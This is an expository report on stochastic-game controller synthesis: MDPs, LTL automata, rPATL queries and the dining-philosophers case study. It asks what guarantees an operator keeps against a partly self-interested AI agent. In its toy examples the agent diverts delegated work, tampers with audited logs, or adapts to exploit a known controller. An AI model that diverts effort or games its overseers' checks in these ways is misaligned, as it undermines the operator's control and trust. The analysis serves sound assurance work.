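# Stochastic game synthesis and what it guarantees against a partly cooperative, partly self-interested AI agent

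## What a synthesised controller guarantees, and under which assumption

Controller synthesis automatically computes a rule for choosing actions, given a mathematical model of a system and a formal specification of what the system should do. When the model includes chance, synthesis produces a controller and the probability that the specification holds under it. That probability is a mathematical result about the model, obtained without running the system. The methods come from probabilistic model checking, which automatically computes the probability that a temporal property holds, taking the whole probabilistic model into account. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) date some of the earliest algorithms to the 1980s, when the aim was to show that randomised programs were correct, and describe a clear shift in recent years towards synthesising controllers,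 above all for robots and other autonomous systems.

The operator may need such a proof for a system they only partly control, where another agent has objectives that overlap with theirs but aren't identical. Kwiatkowska (2016), in *Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games*, motivates game models with this sort of case, noting that people increasingly want to delegate everyday tasks to autonomous devices and that goals such as safety and fuel efficiency conflict. Computing a probability for the whole system requires some assumption about the other agent, which this report calls the opponent model. The opponent model may list only the actions open to the agent, or it may also include their probabilities, or the agent's payoffs or goals.

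A small game illustrates the dependence. An operator can do a task alone, with a 0.7 chance of success, or delegate it to an agent. The agent then either helps, and the task succeeds with probability 0.95, or diverts effort to a goal of its own, and the chance of success falls to 0.2. Whether the operator should delegate, and what probability of success the operator can prove, depend on the opponent model. The provable probability can be 0.875, 0.7 or 0.95. Deriving these values requires some definitions.

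### Models and strategies

The simplest model is a Markov chain: a finite set of states and, for each state, a fixed probability distribution over the next one. Nobody chooses anything. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds one decision-maker, who picks an action in each state before chance decides the successor. In full, an MDP consists of

- a finite set of states S, one of them the initial state;
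- a finite set of actions A;
- a function δ that gives, for each state and each action available there, a distribution over successor states;
- a labelling L that lists the basic facts true in each state, such as "crashed" or "task done".

In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial for the model checker Storm, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) treat a Markov chain as an MDP with a single choice per state. They also note that fixing a strategy for an MDP produces a Markov chain. The probability of an event is well defined only after the strategy is fixed, because until then some choices are still open.

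In a turn-based stochastic game, each state belongs to one player, who picks the action there. In a concurrent game, all players act at once without seeing each other's choices, and their joint action determines the probability distribution over next states. The delegation game is turn-based because the operator moves first, and the agent then moves if the operator has delegated. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, give another turn-based example, in which a human steers a robot east or west and the robot decides whether to go slow or fast. Parker (2023), in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, considers turn-based games appropriate when agents naturally alternate, and concurrent games more realistic when agents run side by side.

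A strategy, or controller, maps each finite history of the system to a probability distribution over the actions available at the end of that history. A memoryless strategy uses only the current state, while a finite-memory strategy also uses one of finitely many modes, which it updates during the run.

A controller can need memory even in a small model. In *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Kwiatkowska and Parker use a robot on a grid of two rows and three columns. The robot starts at the top left and has three moves to reach either of two target cells, at the top right and the bottom left. If it arrives in the bottom middle cell after one move, it should go east, because that route reaches a target with probability 0.9. If it arrives there after two moves, the eastern route is too long and it should go west. The controller therefore has to count moves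 to choose correctly.

Randomisation matters mostly when players move at the same time. Suppose an operator can audit one of two logs while the agent tampers with one of them. An operator who always audits the first log catches nothing if the agent always picks the second. An operator who chooses by a fair coin flip catches the tampering with probability 1/2 whatever the agent does. Parker notes that deterministic memoryless strategies are enough in turn-based games where the aim is to reach some set of states.

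### Specifications in linear temporal logic

A specification has to separate good runs of the system from bad ones. Linear temporal logic (LTL) does this for infinite runs. It combines basic facts with "and", "or" and "not", and adds a handful of temporal operators: X p (p holds in the next state), p U q (q holds at some point, and p holds until then), F p (p holds eventually) and G p (p holds always). Nesting them gives most of what an operator would want to write down:

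- ¬crash U target: the system reaches its target and does not crash on the way.
- G F p: p holds infinitely often, or "always eventually p".
- G (request → F reply): every request gets a reply at some later point.

Each run either satisfies a formula or fails it. Together, the operator's strategy and the agent's strategy determine a probability distribution over runs, and therefore the probability that a run satisfies the formula. In the delegation game, the formula is F success.

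### From a formula to a controller

The computation for F success is easy because it only requires the probability of reaching a state labelled "success". A formula such as G F p is harder because no finite part of a run can show whether it holds. The standard procedure reduces the harder case to the easier one. The grid robot illustrates this, this time with the specification (G ¬hazard) ∧ (G F goal). The robot should never enter the hazard, which is the top middle cell, and should visit the goal at the bottom right infinitely often.

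The first step translates the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the labels of a run one at a time and has exactly one next state for each label. The automaton has a list of pairs of state sets, (L₁, K₁), (L₂, K₂) and so on. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits L only finitely often and K infinitely often. The robot's automaton needs only three states: "nothing new", "goal just visited" and "hazard entered", which it never leaves once reached. It needs only one pair, with "hazard entered" in L and "goal just visited" in K.

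*Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2011) points out that deterministic Büchi automata, which are simpler and have just one set of states to visit infinitely often, cannot express F G p, "from some point on, always p". A Rabin automaton can express it with only two states, one for "p just held" and one for "p just failed", and accepts if the failures eventually stop.

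The next step is to build the product of the model and the automaton. Its states are pairs (s, q), where s is a state of the model and q is a state of the automaton. The model moves according to its own probabilities, and q changes according to the labels along the way. The product is also an MDP, but a larger one. For the robot, it has at most 6 × 3 = 18 pairs, several of them unreachable. Because the automaton is deterministic, it has exactly one next state at each step, so every path through the model corresponds to exactly one path through the product, and all probabilities carry over unchanged.

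The third step is to find the accepting end components of the product. An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, such that those actions never lead out of the set and every state in it can reach every other. It is accepting if, for some Rabin pair, it contains a state from K and none from L. Once a run is inside an accepting end component, the controller can keep it there and visit every state infinitely often, which satisfies the formula with probability 1. The robot has such a component in the bottom middle and bottom right cells, because it can move back and forth between them forever, avoiding the hazard and visiting the goal each time. A Markov chain has no actions to choose, so the search is for sets of states that a run can never leave. *Controller Synthesis Method for Multi-Agent System Based on Temporal Logic Specification* (Huang and Cao, 2025) uses that version,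 with the other agent's action probabilities fixed in advance.

What remains is reachability. For each product state s, let x(s) be the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component. It equals 1 inside such a component and 0 where none is reachable. Elsewhere

x(s) = max over actions a of Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · x(s′),

where the sum runs over successors s′. Tools solve this by linear programming or, more often, by value iteration, which starts from a rough guess and applies the equation repeatedly. For the robot Kwiatkowska and Parker get 0.1. The only useful first move is south, which takes the robot to the bottom middle cell with probability 0.1, into the hazard with probability 0.1 and otherwise into a cell where it gets stuck.

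Relaxing the specification shows which parts cause this poor result. If the robot only has to reach the goal once and may cross the hazard, the probability rises to 0.5. If it must avoid the hazard with probability at least 0.7, instead of on every run that counts, the best probability of visiting the goal forever is 41/180, or about 0.23. To achieve this, the controller has to randomise its first move, going east about 32% of the time.

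Finally, the optimal strategy for the product becomes a controller for the original model, with one memory mode per automaton state. The procedure's complexity is polynomial in the size of the model and, in the worst case, doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Forejt and colleagues say that in practice both the formula and its automaton are much smaller than the model.

A second player changes the middle of this procedure, because end components rely on a single decision-maker who is willing to stay inside them, and another agent may prefer to leave. For turn-based games, a tool can instead translate the formula into a deterministic parity automaton, which gives each state a number and, in the usual convention, accepts a run if the highest number that recurs forever is even. The product is then a stochastic parity game. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple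 Stochastic Games*, by Berthon, Katoen and Zhou, shows how to convert such a game in polynomial time into one with a reachability objective. The last step is therefore again an equation for x(s), but it now takes the maximum over actions in the operator's states and the minimum in the agent's.

### Three meanings of "guarantee"

Kwiatkowska and Parker say that synthesised controllers are correct "at least with respect to the specified model and property". That model includes the other agent. Write P(σ, τ) for the probability that the specification holds when the operator follows controller σ and the agent follows strategy τ. A synthesis tool may establish that P(σ, τ) ≥ θ for one particular τ, for every τ, or only for a τ that forms an equilibrium with σ. People call all three results "guarantees", but they are not equivalent in the delegation game.

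Take the single known τ first. If the agent helps with a known probability p, its choice is just another chance event and the game collapses into an MDP. Delegating succeeds with probability

0.95p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.75p.

If the agent helps with probability p = 0.9, the success probability is 0.875 and the operator should delegate. Delegating beats acting alone whenever p is above 2/3. The proof depends on the assumed value of p. If the agent helps only 60% of the time, success drops to 0.65 and the operator would have done better alone. An operator who knows only that p lies between 0.7 and 0.95 can still prove a success probability of at least 0.725 by using p = 0.7, the least favourable value.

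A bound that holds for every τ requires no value of p. Model checkers for stochastic games accept queries such as ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ P≥0.7 [F success], which is true if some controller σ makes the probability of success at least 0.7 against every agent strategy τ. The double brackets name the players who must secure the property, in Kwiatkowska's words, "no matter what" the others do. In the delegation game, the equation for x gives min(0.95, 0.2) = 0.2 at the agent's state and max(0.7, 0.2) = 0.7 at the operator's state, so the operator works alone. The worst-case value is the highest probability a controller can secure whatever the other players do within the model, which here is 0.7.

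In the definition, τ comes after σ, so the bound covers an agent that has read the controller and tailored its behaviour to it. Committing first does not put the operator at a disadvantage in turn-based games, because these games are determined. As Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain in their 2021 overview, this means that the best value the operator can secure by committing first equals the value to which the agent can hold the operator by committing first.

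The calculation does not use the agent's own objectives, so the result is 0.7 whether the agent shares nearly all of the operator's aims or none of them. Also, "whatever the agent does" covers only the actions in the model. If a real agent can interfere with the operator's solo work, and the model has no such action, then 0.7 is not a bound for the real system.

To compute what the operator can guarantee against an agent outside its control, the model has to record who makes each choice. An MDP that treats the agent's choice as one more open action doesn't record this, so neither its maximum nor its minimum probability of success is that guarantee. In the delegation game, the maximum is 0.95, which assumes the operator controls both choices. The minimum is 0.2, which assumes the operator's own choice is hostile too.

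The third kind of guarantee uses the agent's objectives directly and relies on a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Suppose the agent receives a payoff of 1 for helping and 0.6 for diverting, and the operator knows this. A rational agent helps, so the operator delegates and succeeds with probability 0.95. If the payoff for diverting is 1.2, a rational agent diverts. The operator foresees this and works alone again, succeeding with probability 0.7.

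Even in the favourable case, the delegation game also has a Nash equilibrium in which the operator works alone because the agent would divert the task if it got it. The operator would lose by delegating, and the agent cannot gain by changing a choice it never gets to make. Yet if the operator did delegate, diverting would be against the agent's own interest. To exclude such cases, Kwiatkowska and colleagues restrict attention to subgame-perfect equilibria, in which the strategies form an equilibrium from every state, including states that play never reaches. In the delegation game, the only such equilibrium is the one in which the agent helps.

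| Opponent model | Operator's choice | Proven success | Success if the agent always diverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with probability 0.9 | Delegate | 0.875 | 0.2 |
| Any behaviour in the model | Work alone | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Rational; helping pays 1, diverting 0.6 | Delegate | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Rational; helping pays 1, diverting 1.2 | Work alone | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The two delegating controllers look alike in the last column, but smaller errors affect them differently. An error of 0.1 in p changes the success probability by 0.075. An error in the payoffs has no effect until the payoff for diverting passes 1, when the success probability drops at once from 0.95 to 0.2. If an operator estimates that payoff at 0.99 when it is really 1.01, the proof is valid for the modelled game, but the real agent diverts every time.

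How much the opponent model matters also depends on the formula. The numbers above are all for a single attempt. If the operator can retry a failed task without limit and the specification is still F success, an agent that always diverts succeeds within n attempts with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which tends to 1. Every opponent model in the table then yields probability 1, so the guarantee is the same for a helpful agent as for a useless one. With a limit of three attempts, working alone succeeds with probability 0.973, while delegating each time to an agent that diverts succeeds with probability 0.488.

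## Three dining philosophers, one with a known random policy

Huang and Cao want to synthesise controllers for what they call "semi-cooperative semi-competitive" systems, in which some players work together and others compete with them. That sounds close to the problem of an operator with a partly cooperative agent, but their opponent model requires the probability of every action the other agent might take in every state. In the delegation game, this corresponds to knowing that the agent helps with probability 0.9, which let the operator prove a success probability of 0.875.

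### The model and the algorithm

The model has k players, split into a cooperating group P, which the controller commands, and a competing group Q, which it doesn't. At each step all players pick an action at the same time. The model consists of

- a set X of states, with an initial state and labels;
- a set A of actions;
- for each player i, a function pᵢ(x, a), the probability that player i picks action a in state x;
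- a function f that gives the next state for each state and joint action.

Only the players' choices are random, because f allows just one successor for each joint action. The players choose independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities.

A controller is a function C that assigns to each state one joint action for the players in P. It overrides their own distributions, and only those of group Q still matter. The system then moves from x to x′ with probability

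Σ ∏ pᵢ(x, aᵢ),

where the product runs over the players i in Q, and the sum over those of their joint actions that lead from x to x′ when group P plays C(x). This is a Markov chain. The synthesis problem is to find a controller under which the chain satisfies an LTL formula with probability at least θ. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Translate the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton.
2. List every possible controller.
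3. Take the next controller on the list and build the Markov chain it produces.
4. Form the product of this chain with the automaton.
5. Find the strongly connected components of the product, keep those that no transition leaves, and of these keep the ones that satisfy a Rabin pair.
6. Compute the probability of reaching one of the remaining components. If it is at least θ, return the controller. Otherwise go back to step 3, and return "null" when the list runs out.

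### Three philosophers and three forks

The case study is a three-philosopher version of the dining philosophers problem, a standard exercise in concurrent programming. The philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. A philosopher is thinking (A), hungry without a fork (B), holding one fork and waiting for the other (C or D, depending on which fork), or eating (E). That makes 5³ = 125 joint states. A hungry philosopher can pick up a fork or wait. After eating, a philosopher puts both forks down at once. The model has no action for putting down a single fork, so if all three pick up their left forks, or all three their right forks, they wait forever.

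The controller commands philosophers 1 and 2. Philosopher 3 follows a fixed random policy p₃, under which, for example, a thinking philosopher 3 becomes hungry with probability 0.5. The specification G(F q₁ ∧ F q₂) requires philosophers 1 and 2 to each eat infinitely often, where q₁ and q₂ mean that philosophers 1 and 2, respectively, are eating. With the threshold θ at 0.8, Huang and Cao obtain a controller under which the system can reach 17 of the 125 states. The model checker PRISM computes that the specification holds with probability 1.

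The controller has 17 entries, but it is easier to follow as a routine. Its main part is a round that starts in state (B,B,A), where philosophers 1 and 2 are hungry and philosopher 3 is thinking. The dot stands for any state philosopher 3 can be in at that point.

| State | Philosopher 1 | Philosopher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (B,B,A) | picks up a fork | picks up a fork, on the opposite side |
| (D,C,·) | picks up the second fork | waits |
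| (E,C,·) | puts both forks down | picks up the second fork |
| (A,E,·) | thinks | puts both forks down |

When philosophers 1 and 2 reach in opposite directions, they reach either for the fork between them or for the two outer forks, which they share with philosopher 3. They can't both hold the fork between them, so they must be taking the outer two. Philosopher 3 then has no fork to pick up until philosopher 1 has finished eating. Once the system reaches (B,B,A), philosopher 1 is eating two steps later and philosopher 2 three steps later, whatever philosopher 3 does.

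In the other states, the controller waits. If all three philosophers are hungry, in (B,B,B), philosophers 1 and 2 wait while philosopher 3 picks up one fork, then the other, and eats. When philosopher 3 goes back to thinking, the system is in (B,B,A) and the round begins. The waiting probably avoids a clash, since in (B,B,B) philosopher 3 might reach for the same fork as one of the others at the same moment.

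### Competition without motives

Philosopher 3 competes with the other two only by needing the same forks. The model gives philosopher 3 no payoff and no specification. It has a label q₃ for "philosopher 3 is eating", but the specification doesn't use it. If philosopher 3 wanted the others to starve, or wanted them to eat as often as possible, the algorithm would still return the same controller with the same probability, as long as p₃ stayed the same. So "semi-competitive" refers to how Huang and Cao group the players, not to mixed motives.

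A modeller who cares about motives has to turn them into probabilities before synthesis. In the delegation game, payoffs that favour helping become p = 1, and payoffs that favour diverting become p = 0. A model that contains only p leaves out the payoffs, so the modeller can't use it to find out that p needs to change.

Under the published controller, philosopher 3 also eats infinitely often with probability 1 if it follows p₃, because the other two finish at most one round before they stand aside for it. A philosopher 3 that only wanted to eat would have little reason to obstruct them. But the search only happened to find this controller, and the algorithm would also have accepted one that starved philosopher 3.

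### A Markov decision process, solved the long way

With p₃ fixed, philosopher 3 is one more source of chance. Each state x and joint action u of philosophers 1 and 2 determine a probability distribution over next states, and these distributions form the transition function of an MDP. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (Randour, 2025), a survey of how complex controllers need to be, uses the convention that chance counts as half a player. A stochastic game with an adversary is then a 2½-player game, while an MDP, such as Huang and Cao's synthesis problem with three philosophers, is a 1½-player game.

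The difference affects how hard the problem is to solve. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, notes that fixing a memoryless strategy for one player of a stochastic game generally leaves an MDP for the other. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for MDPs with parity objectives, which can express any LTL formula once it is translated into an automaton. No such algorithm was known at the time for turn-based stochastic games. The best known result placed the problem of deciding whether the value reaches a given threshold in both NP and coNP, which leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

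So the usual procedure for an MDP applies, starting with the product of the model and the automaton. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), a survey of software for probabilistic models, lists LTL for MDPs among the things that both PRISM and Storm support. PRISM is also the tool that Huang and Cao use to check their finished controller. They could have given it the MDP and a single query,

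Pmax=? [ (G F q₁) ∧ (G F q₂) ].

A deterministic automaton for this formula needs only three states: "philosopher 1 has to eat next", "philosopher 2 has to eat next" and "both have just eaten". The product has at most 125 × 3 = 375 states, and the computation has one unknown per state.

Listing the controllers takes far more computation. If the controlled pair had just two joint actions in each of the 125 states, there would be 2¹²⁵ controllers, or about 4.3 × 10³⁷. Huang and Cao call the enumeration relatively straightforward and don't explain how their search handled it. A sensible search would skip the choices in states that a controller never reaches and stop at the first controller that passes, so it may need to check only a tiny part of the list. If no controller passes, the search can't stop early. Huang and Cao warn that the state space explodes as agents are added, but the number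 of controllers grows much faster. A fourth philosopher would raise the number of states to 625 and the number of controllers, again with two choices per state, to about 10¹⁸⁸.

The MDP route also gives a better answer than the enumeration, because it computes the highest probability that any controller can achieve, which answers the question for every threshold. The enumeration returns the first controller that reaches θ, which may not be the best. If it returns "null", it has ruled out only the restricted kind of controller on its list.

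### A controller that cannot take turns

Huang and Cao's controller is severely restricted. It is a function from states to joint actions, so it has no memory and can't randomise. Randour gives a small example in which such a controller fails. A hub has two exits, one leading past a label a and back to the hub, the other past a label b and back. The specification is G F a ∧ G F b, the same formula as the philosophers' apart from the names. An operator faces a similar problem if they have a single agent and each morning give it one of two recurring jobs, neither of which may lapse.

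A memoryless deterministic controller has to choose the same exit every time. If it always takes the first, b never occurs, and if it always takes the second, a never occurs, so the specification has probability 0 either way. A controller with one bit of memory can alternate between the exits and satisfy the specification with probability 1. Huang and Cao's algorithm would return "null" on this model for any threshold above 0, even though that controller exists.

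This happens because the algorithm fixes the controller in step 2, before it forms the product with the automaton in step 4, so the controller cannot use the automaton's state. The MDP procedure forms the product first. The controller's choice can then depend on the pair (s, q), where q records which label is due, so at the hub it can choose the first exit when a is due and the second when b is due. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019), which deals with robots steered jointly by a human and an autonomy protocol, states the general result that memoryless strategies on the product are enough to achieve the maximum probability of satisfying an LTL formula. The controller therefore needs no memory beyond the automaton's state.

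Randomisation can also replace the bit of memory at the hub. As Randour points out, a memoryless controller that gives both exits positive probability visits both labels infinitely often with probability 1. The gaps between visits to the same label are occasionally long. Huang and Cao's definition excludes this solution too.

This problem doesn't arise with the philosophers, because the joint state happens to show whose turn it is. In (D,C,·) philosopher 1 is about to eat, and in (E,C,·) philosopher 2 is. A model that described the table more coarsely could well lose this information.

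### Philosopher 3 waits forever

The patient part of the controller has philosophers 1 and 2 wait in (B,B,B) for philosopher 3 to act, so the system gets stuck there if philosopher 3 also waits.

It seems very likely that p₃ lets philosopher 3 wait in (B,B,B). A hungry philosopher can wait while forks are free, since the controller makes philosophers 1 and 2 do so in that state. Huang and Cao's sample figures for philosopher 1, before the controller takes over, also include waiting: in state (B,A,A), with every fork free, philosopher 1 picks up one fork with probability 0.7, picks up the other with probability 0.2, and waits with probability 0.1. The published controller shows philosopher 3 waiting too, because only (E,C,B) can follow (D,C,B), but in (D,C,B) the others hold both of philosopher 3's forks and it has no alternative. If philosopher 3 can't wait in (B,B,B), the model assumes that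 it always grabs a free fork as soon as it is hungry, and the proof doesn't cover any hesitation.

Suppose philosopher 3 still follows p₃, except that it waits whenever it is hungry and has no fork. It eventually becomes hungry. If philosophers 1 and 2 are in the middle of a round, they finish it, think, become hungry again, and arrive in (B,B,B), where all three stay forever. The probability of G(F q₁ ∧ F q₂) therefore drops from 1 to 0.

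The loss comes early, too. From the start, philosophers 1 and 2 get to eat only if philosopher 3 goes on thinking in the first step, which has probability 0.5. For a second round it has to think for six steps in a row, for a third round eleven, and so on. The expected number of meals for each of them is

0.5 + 0.5⁶ + 0.5¹¹ + … = 16/31,

or about half a meal over an infinite run. The gap between the threshold of 0.8 and the result of 1 may look like a safety margin, but it offers no protection against this.

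In this case the fault lies in the controller, because a better one exists. Philosopher 3 isn't holding any forks, so Philosophers 1 and 2 could wait for, say, 100 steps in (B,B,B) and then take the forks themselves. This controller satisfies the specification with probability 1 against the philosopher that waits forever. If a clash over a fork just leaves the fork on the table, the limited wait doesn't lower the probability of satisfying the specification against the original p₃ either. However, the controller needs memory to count the steps, so it can't be written as a function from joint states to actions.

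No controller helps if philosopher 3 may keep a fork forever. Philosopher 3 shares one fork with each of the others, so whichever fork it keeps, one of them never eats again. The other two cannot stop it from getting a fork. The specification requires philosopher 1 to eat infinitely often, and philosopher 1 puts both forks down after each meal. It is then thinking and needs a step to become hungry before it can reach for a fork, so a hungry philosopher 3 can take their shared fork without competition. The worst-case value is therefore 0 for all controllers, including those that have unlimited memory or randomise. Philosopher 3 can keep a fork by waiting in state C or D, as the controller makes philosopher 2 do in (D,C,A) while the other fork philosopher 2 needs is free.

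Huang and Cao's result of 1 is correct for their p₃, but philosopher 3 could reduce every controller's result to 0 by choosing differently from the same list of actions. An operator cannot tell from the result of 1 which of these situations they are in.

### Why the exact probabilities do not matter

The result is fragile in one respect, but it depends little on p₃'s exact policy. Huang and Cao had to assign specific probabilities to p₃'s choices, but almost any values would have led to the same probability of 1.

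Suppose philosopher 3 gives positive probability to picking up a fork when it is hungry and one is free, to picking up the second fork when it can, and to putting both down after eating. Then there is a path to (B,B,A) from each of the 17 reachable states. Because the chain is finite, we can choose a number of steps k and a probability c > 0 such that, from any of these states, the system reaches (B,B,A) within k steps with probability at least c. The probability of not reaching it within nk steps is at most (1 − c)ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows, however small c is. The system therefore visits (B,B,A) infinitely often with probability 1. Philosophers 1 and 2 each eat within three steps of every visit, so both eat infinitely often with probability 1.

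Only the support of p₃, the set of actions to which it gives positive probability, affects which states have value 1. Chatterjee cites the general theorem that if two concurrent stochastic games have the same states and actions, and the same possible successors for each joint action, then the same states have value 1 in both for a parity objective. Chatterjee also gives a two-state example of why the supports must agree. In one Markov chain, state s₀ returns to itself with probability 1. In the other, it returns to itself with probability 1 − ε and otherwise moves to s₁, where the run stays. Starting from s₀, the probability of visiting s₁ infinitely often is 0 in the first chain and 1 in the second, however small ε is.

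State (B,B,B) has the same structure. Let w be the probability that philosopher 3 waits there in any one step.

| w | Leaves (B,B,B) within 20 steps | Leaves eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.878 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.182 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.020 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the same for every w below 1 and drops only at w = 1. Under G F, a philosopher 3 that waits a thousand steps on average is therefore as good as one that hardly waits. The middle column is more useful to an operator with a deadline, because it declines gradually as w rises. A specification such as "philosopher 1 eats at least once every 20 steps for the next hour" would make the proven probability sensitive to p₃. The operator would then need a better estimate of p₃, but would also get some warning as philosopher 3 became slower.

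### What a fixed policy leaves out

The assumption that p₃ is fixed excludes several kinds of behaviour that one would expect from an agent with aims of its own.

The most important is adaptation to the controller. The algorithm tests every controller on its list against the same p₃, but an agent that has seen the controller at work, or that learns from experience, may change its policy in response. If philosopher 3 wanted to stop the others, waiting in (B,B,B) would be an obvious move against the published controller but pointless against the one that waits only 100 steps. Because the controller determines which behaviour is harmful, there may be no reason to expect that behaviour in p₃ before the controller is running. The natural source for p₃ is a record of past behaviour, but even an accurate record would describe how philosopher 3 behaved towards another controller, or towards none.

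A fixed policy also can't depend on history, except through what the current state records. In the definition, pᵢ may depend on the whole current state, so philosopher 3 could be slower when philosopher 1 holds a fork, but the case study's sample probabilities depend only on each philosopher's own state. To model a philosopher that loses patience after the others have kept it from eating three times, the modeller would need to add a counter to the state. The same is true for an agent that cooperates for the first hundred tasks and then stops. The modeller has to anticipate which history matters, and each addition multiplies the number of states.

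With more than one competing player, assuming that they act independently is also a restriction. Suppose two competing agents each choose between two actions with probability 1/2, and the operator's task fails only if both choose the first. If they choose independently, the failure rate is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If they coordinate so that they always make the same choice, the rate is 1/2, although each agent still chooses each action with probability 1/2.

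The last exclusion is a change in the support, and the philosophers example shows how much can depend on it. A proof that a result has probability 1 remains valid even if the operator gets the probabilities badly wrong, provided they are right about which actions have probability zero. For a result between 0 and 1, such as the 0.875 in the delegation game, the operator also needs the right probabilities.

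### Pedestrians as Markov chains

Robotics researchers were modelling other agents as random processes more than a decade before Huang and Cao, without calling them competitors. In the main example of *Incremental Temporal Logic Synthesis of Control Policies for Robots* (Wongpiromsarn, Ulusoy and colleagues, 2012), an autonomous vehicle has to get through a pedestrian crossing without hitting anyone. The researchers model each pedestrian as a Markov chain over cells of the road, combine the vehicle and all the pedestrians into one MDP, and solve it by the standard procedure, as Huang and Cao could have done.

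*Incremental Control Synthesis in Probabilistic Environments with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Ulusoy, Wongpiromsarn and Belta, 2012) addresses the rapid growth of the state space as agents are added. In its example of a car at a crossing with five pedestrians, the car and each pedestrian have three possible positions, which gives 3⁶ = 729 joint states, and every further pedestrian triples the number. The method first synthesises a controller against a few of the pedestrians and then checks it against all of them, because checking a controller takes less computation than finding one. It also removes states and transitions that later rounds won't need. An operator who runs out of time can stop early and keep a controller that is good but may not be optimal. The operator can set a probability threshold, as in Huang and Cao's problem, or ask for the maximum probability, which Huang and Cao's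 algorithm doesn't offer.

Their opponent model is narrower than Huang and Cao's. A pedestrian's next position depends only on that pedestrian's current position, so modeled pedestrians neither stop for an approaching car nor hurry out of its way. Real pedestrians do both, and a car can change their behavior by edging forward. The error may be harmless for a cautious driver if pedestrians who see the car are more careful than the model predicts, but it could be dangerous if they have learned that this kind of car always brakes.

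Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli (2012), in *Control of Probabilistic Systems under Dynamic, Partially Known Environments*, relax the assumption a little. They model the environment as a set of Markov chains, one for each possible mode, and the controller doesn't know which mode applies. The controller can maximise either the expected probability of success or the worst-case probability over the modes. In the delegation game, suppose the agent helps with probability 0.9 in one mode and 0.5 in the other, and the operator thinks the two equally likely. Delegating then has an expected success probability of 0.725, compared with 0.7 for working alone. Its worst case is 0.575, so an operator who wants the best guarantee across both modes works alone. The guarantee still covers only the modes in the model, which don't include an agent that always diverts.

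## Households sharing electricity, checked against selfish coalitions

An operator who distrusts any list of modes can instead look for a controller that works against everything the other agent could do. This worst-case synthesis requires knowing the other agent's available actions, but not its probabilities, payoffs or goals. In *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, Chen, Forejt and colleagues (2012) extended the model checker PRISM to turn-based stochastic games. They believed this was the first practical work of its kind. One of their main case studies is about neighbours who share a local electricity supply and have agreed to hold back their use when demand is high.

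### Partners and opponents in rPATL

Chen and colleagues write specifications in rPATL, short for probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards. Its central construct is the double-bracket query from the delegation game, with a coalition C, a set of players who work together, inside the brackets:

⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≥q [ψ]

The coalition must have a strategy that makes the probability of ψ at least q, whatever strategies the other players use. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, processes 1 and 2 try to make a protocol terminate within 45 seconds with probability at least 0.95, whatever processes 3 and 4 do. Another operator, R, bounds an expected total, such as energy used, instead of a probability. The variants Pmax=? and Rmax=? return the best value the coalition can guarantee.

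To check such a formula, the tool merges everyone in C into one player and everyone else into a second, keeping the states, actions and probabilities the same. The result is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, even if nobody outside C wants to harm the coalition. Merging the outsiders also covers collusion, which Huang and Cao's model excludes by making the players choose independently.

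rPATL can describe a partly cooperative agent only as obeying completely, by putting it inside the coalition brackets, or as doing the worst it can, by leaving it outside. In the delegation game, ⟨⟨operator, agent⟩⟩ Pmax=? [F success] is 0.95 and ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ Pmax=? [F success] is 0.7. The operator can compare the two values to see how much depends on the agent's cooperation.

### Updating the values

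The tool answers both queries by value iteration on the merged game. Let xₖ(s) be the highest probability of reaching a target state within k steps that the coalition can secure from s. It is 1 in target states for every k, and x₀(s) = 0 everywhere else. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games*, write the update for the coalition's other states as

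xₖ(s) = max over actions a of Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′),

with min in place of max in the opponents' states.

Suppose an operator in state u tries to repair a machine. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, ruins the machine with probability 0.1, and otherwise passes the job to an agent in state v. The agent can hand the job back or try the repair itself, which succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise ruins the machine.

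| k | xₖ(u) | xₖ(v) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 + 0.4 · 0 = 0.5 | min(0, 0.3) = 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 + 0.4 · 0 = 0.5 | min(0.5, 0.3) = 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 + 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.62 | min(0.5, 0.3) = 0.3 |

With one step left, the agent does the most damage by handing the job back, because time then runs out. With more time, it does more damage by attempting the job itself. The values settle at 0.62. If the agent were inside the coalition, it would always hand the job back, and the value would be 5/6, or about 0.83.

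In most models the values approach their limit without reaching it, so the tool stops when successive values are close together. Šimaitis (2013), in a doctoral thesis also called *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, warns that neither of the stopping checks compared there guarantees a correct result. The error can be large. Suppose that in each step a system fails permanently with probability one in ten million, becomes permanently safe with the same probability, and otherwise stays as it is. It eventually fails with probability 1/2, but the first update raises the computed probability of failure only from 0 to 0.0000001. A tool that stops when no value changes by more than 0.000001 would stop there, and the operator would believe the system is almost certainly safe.

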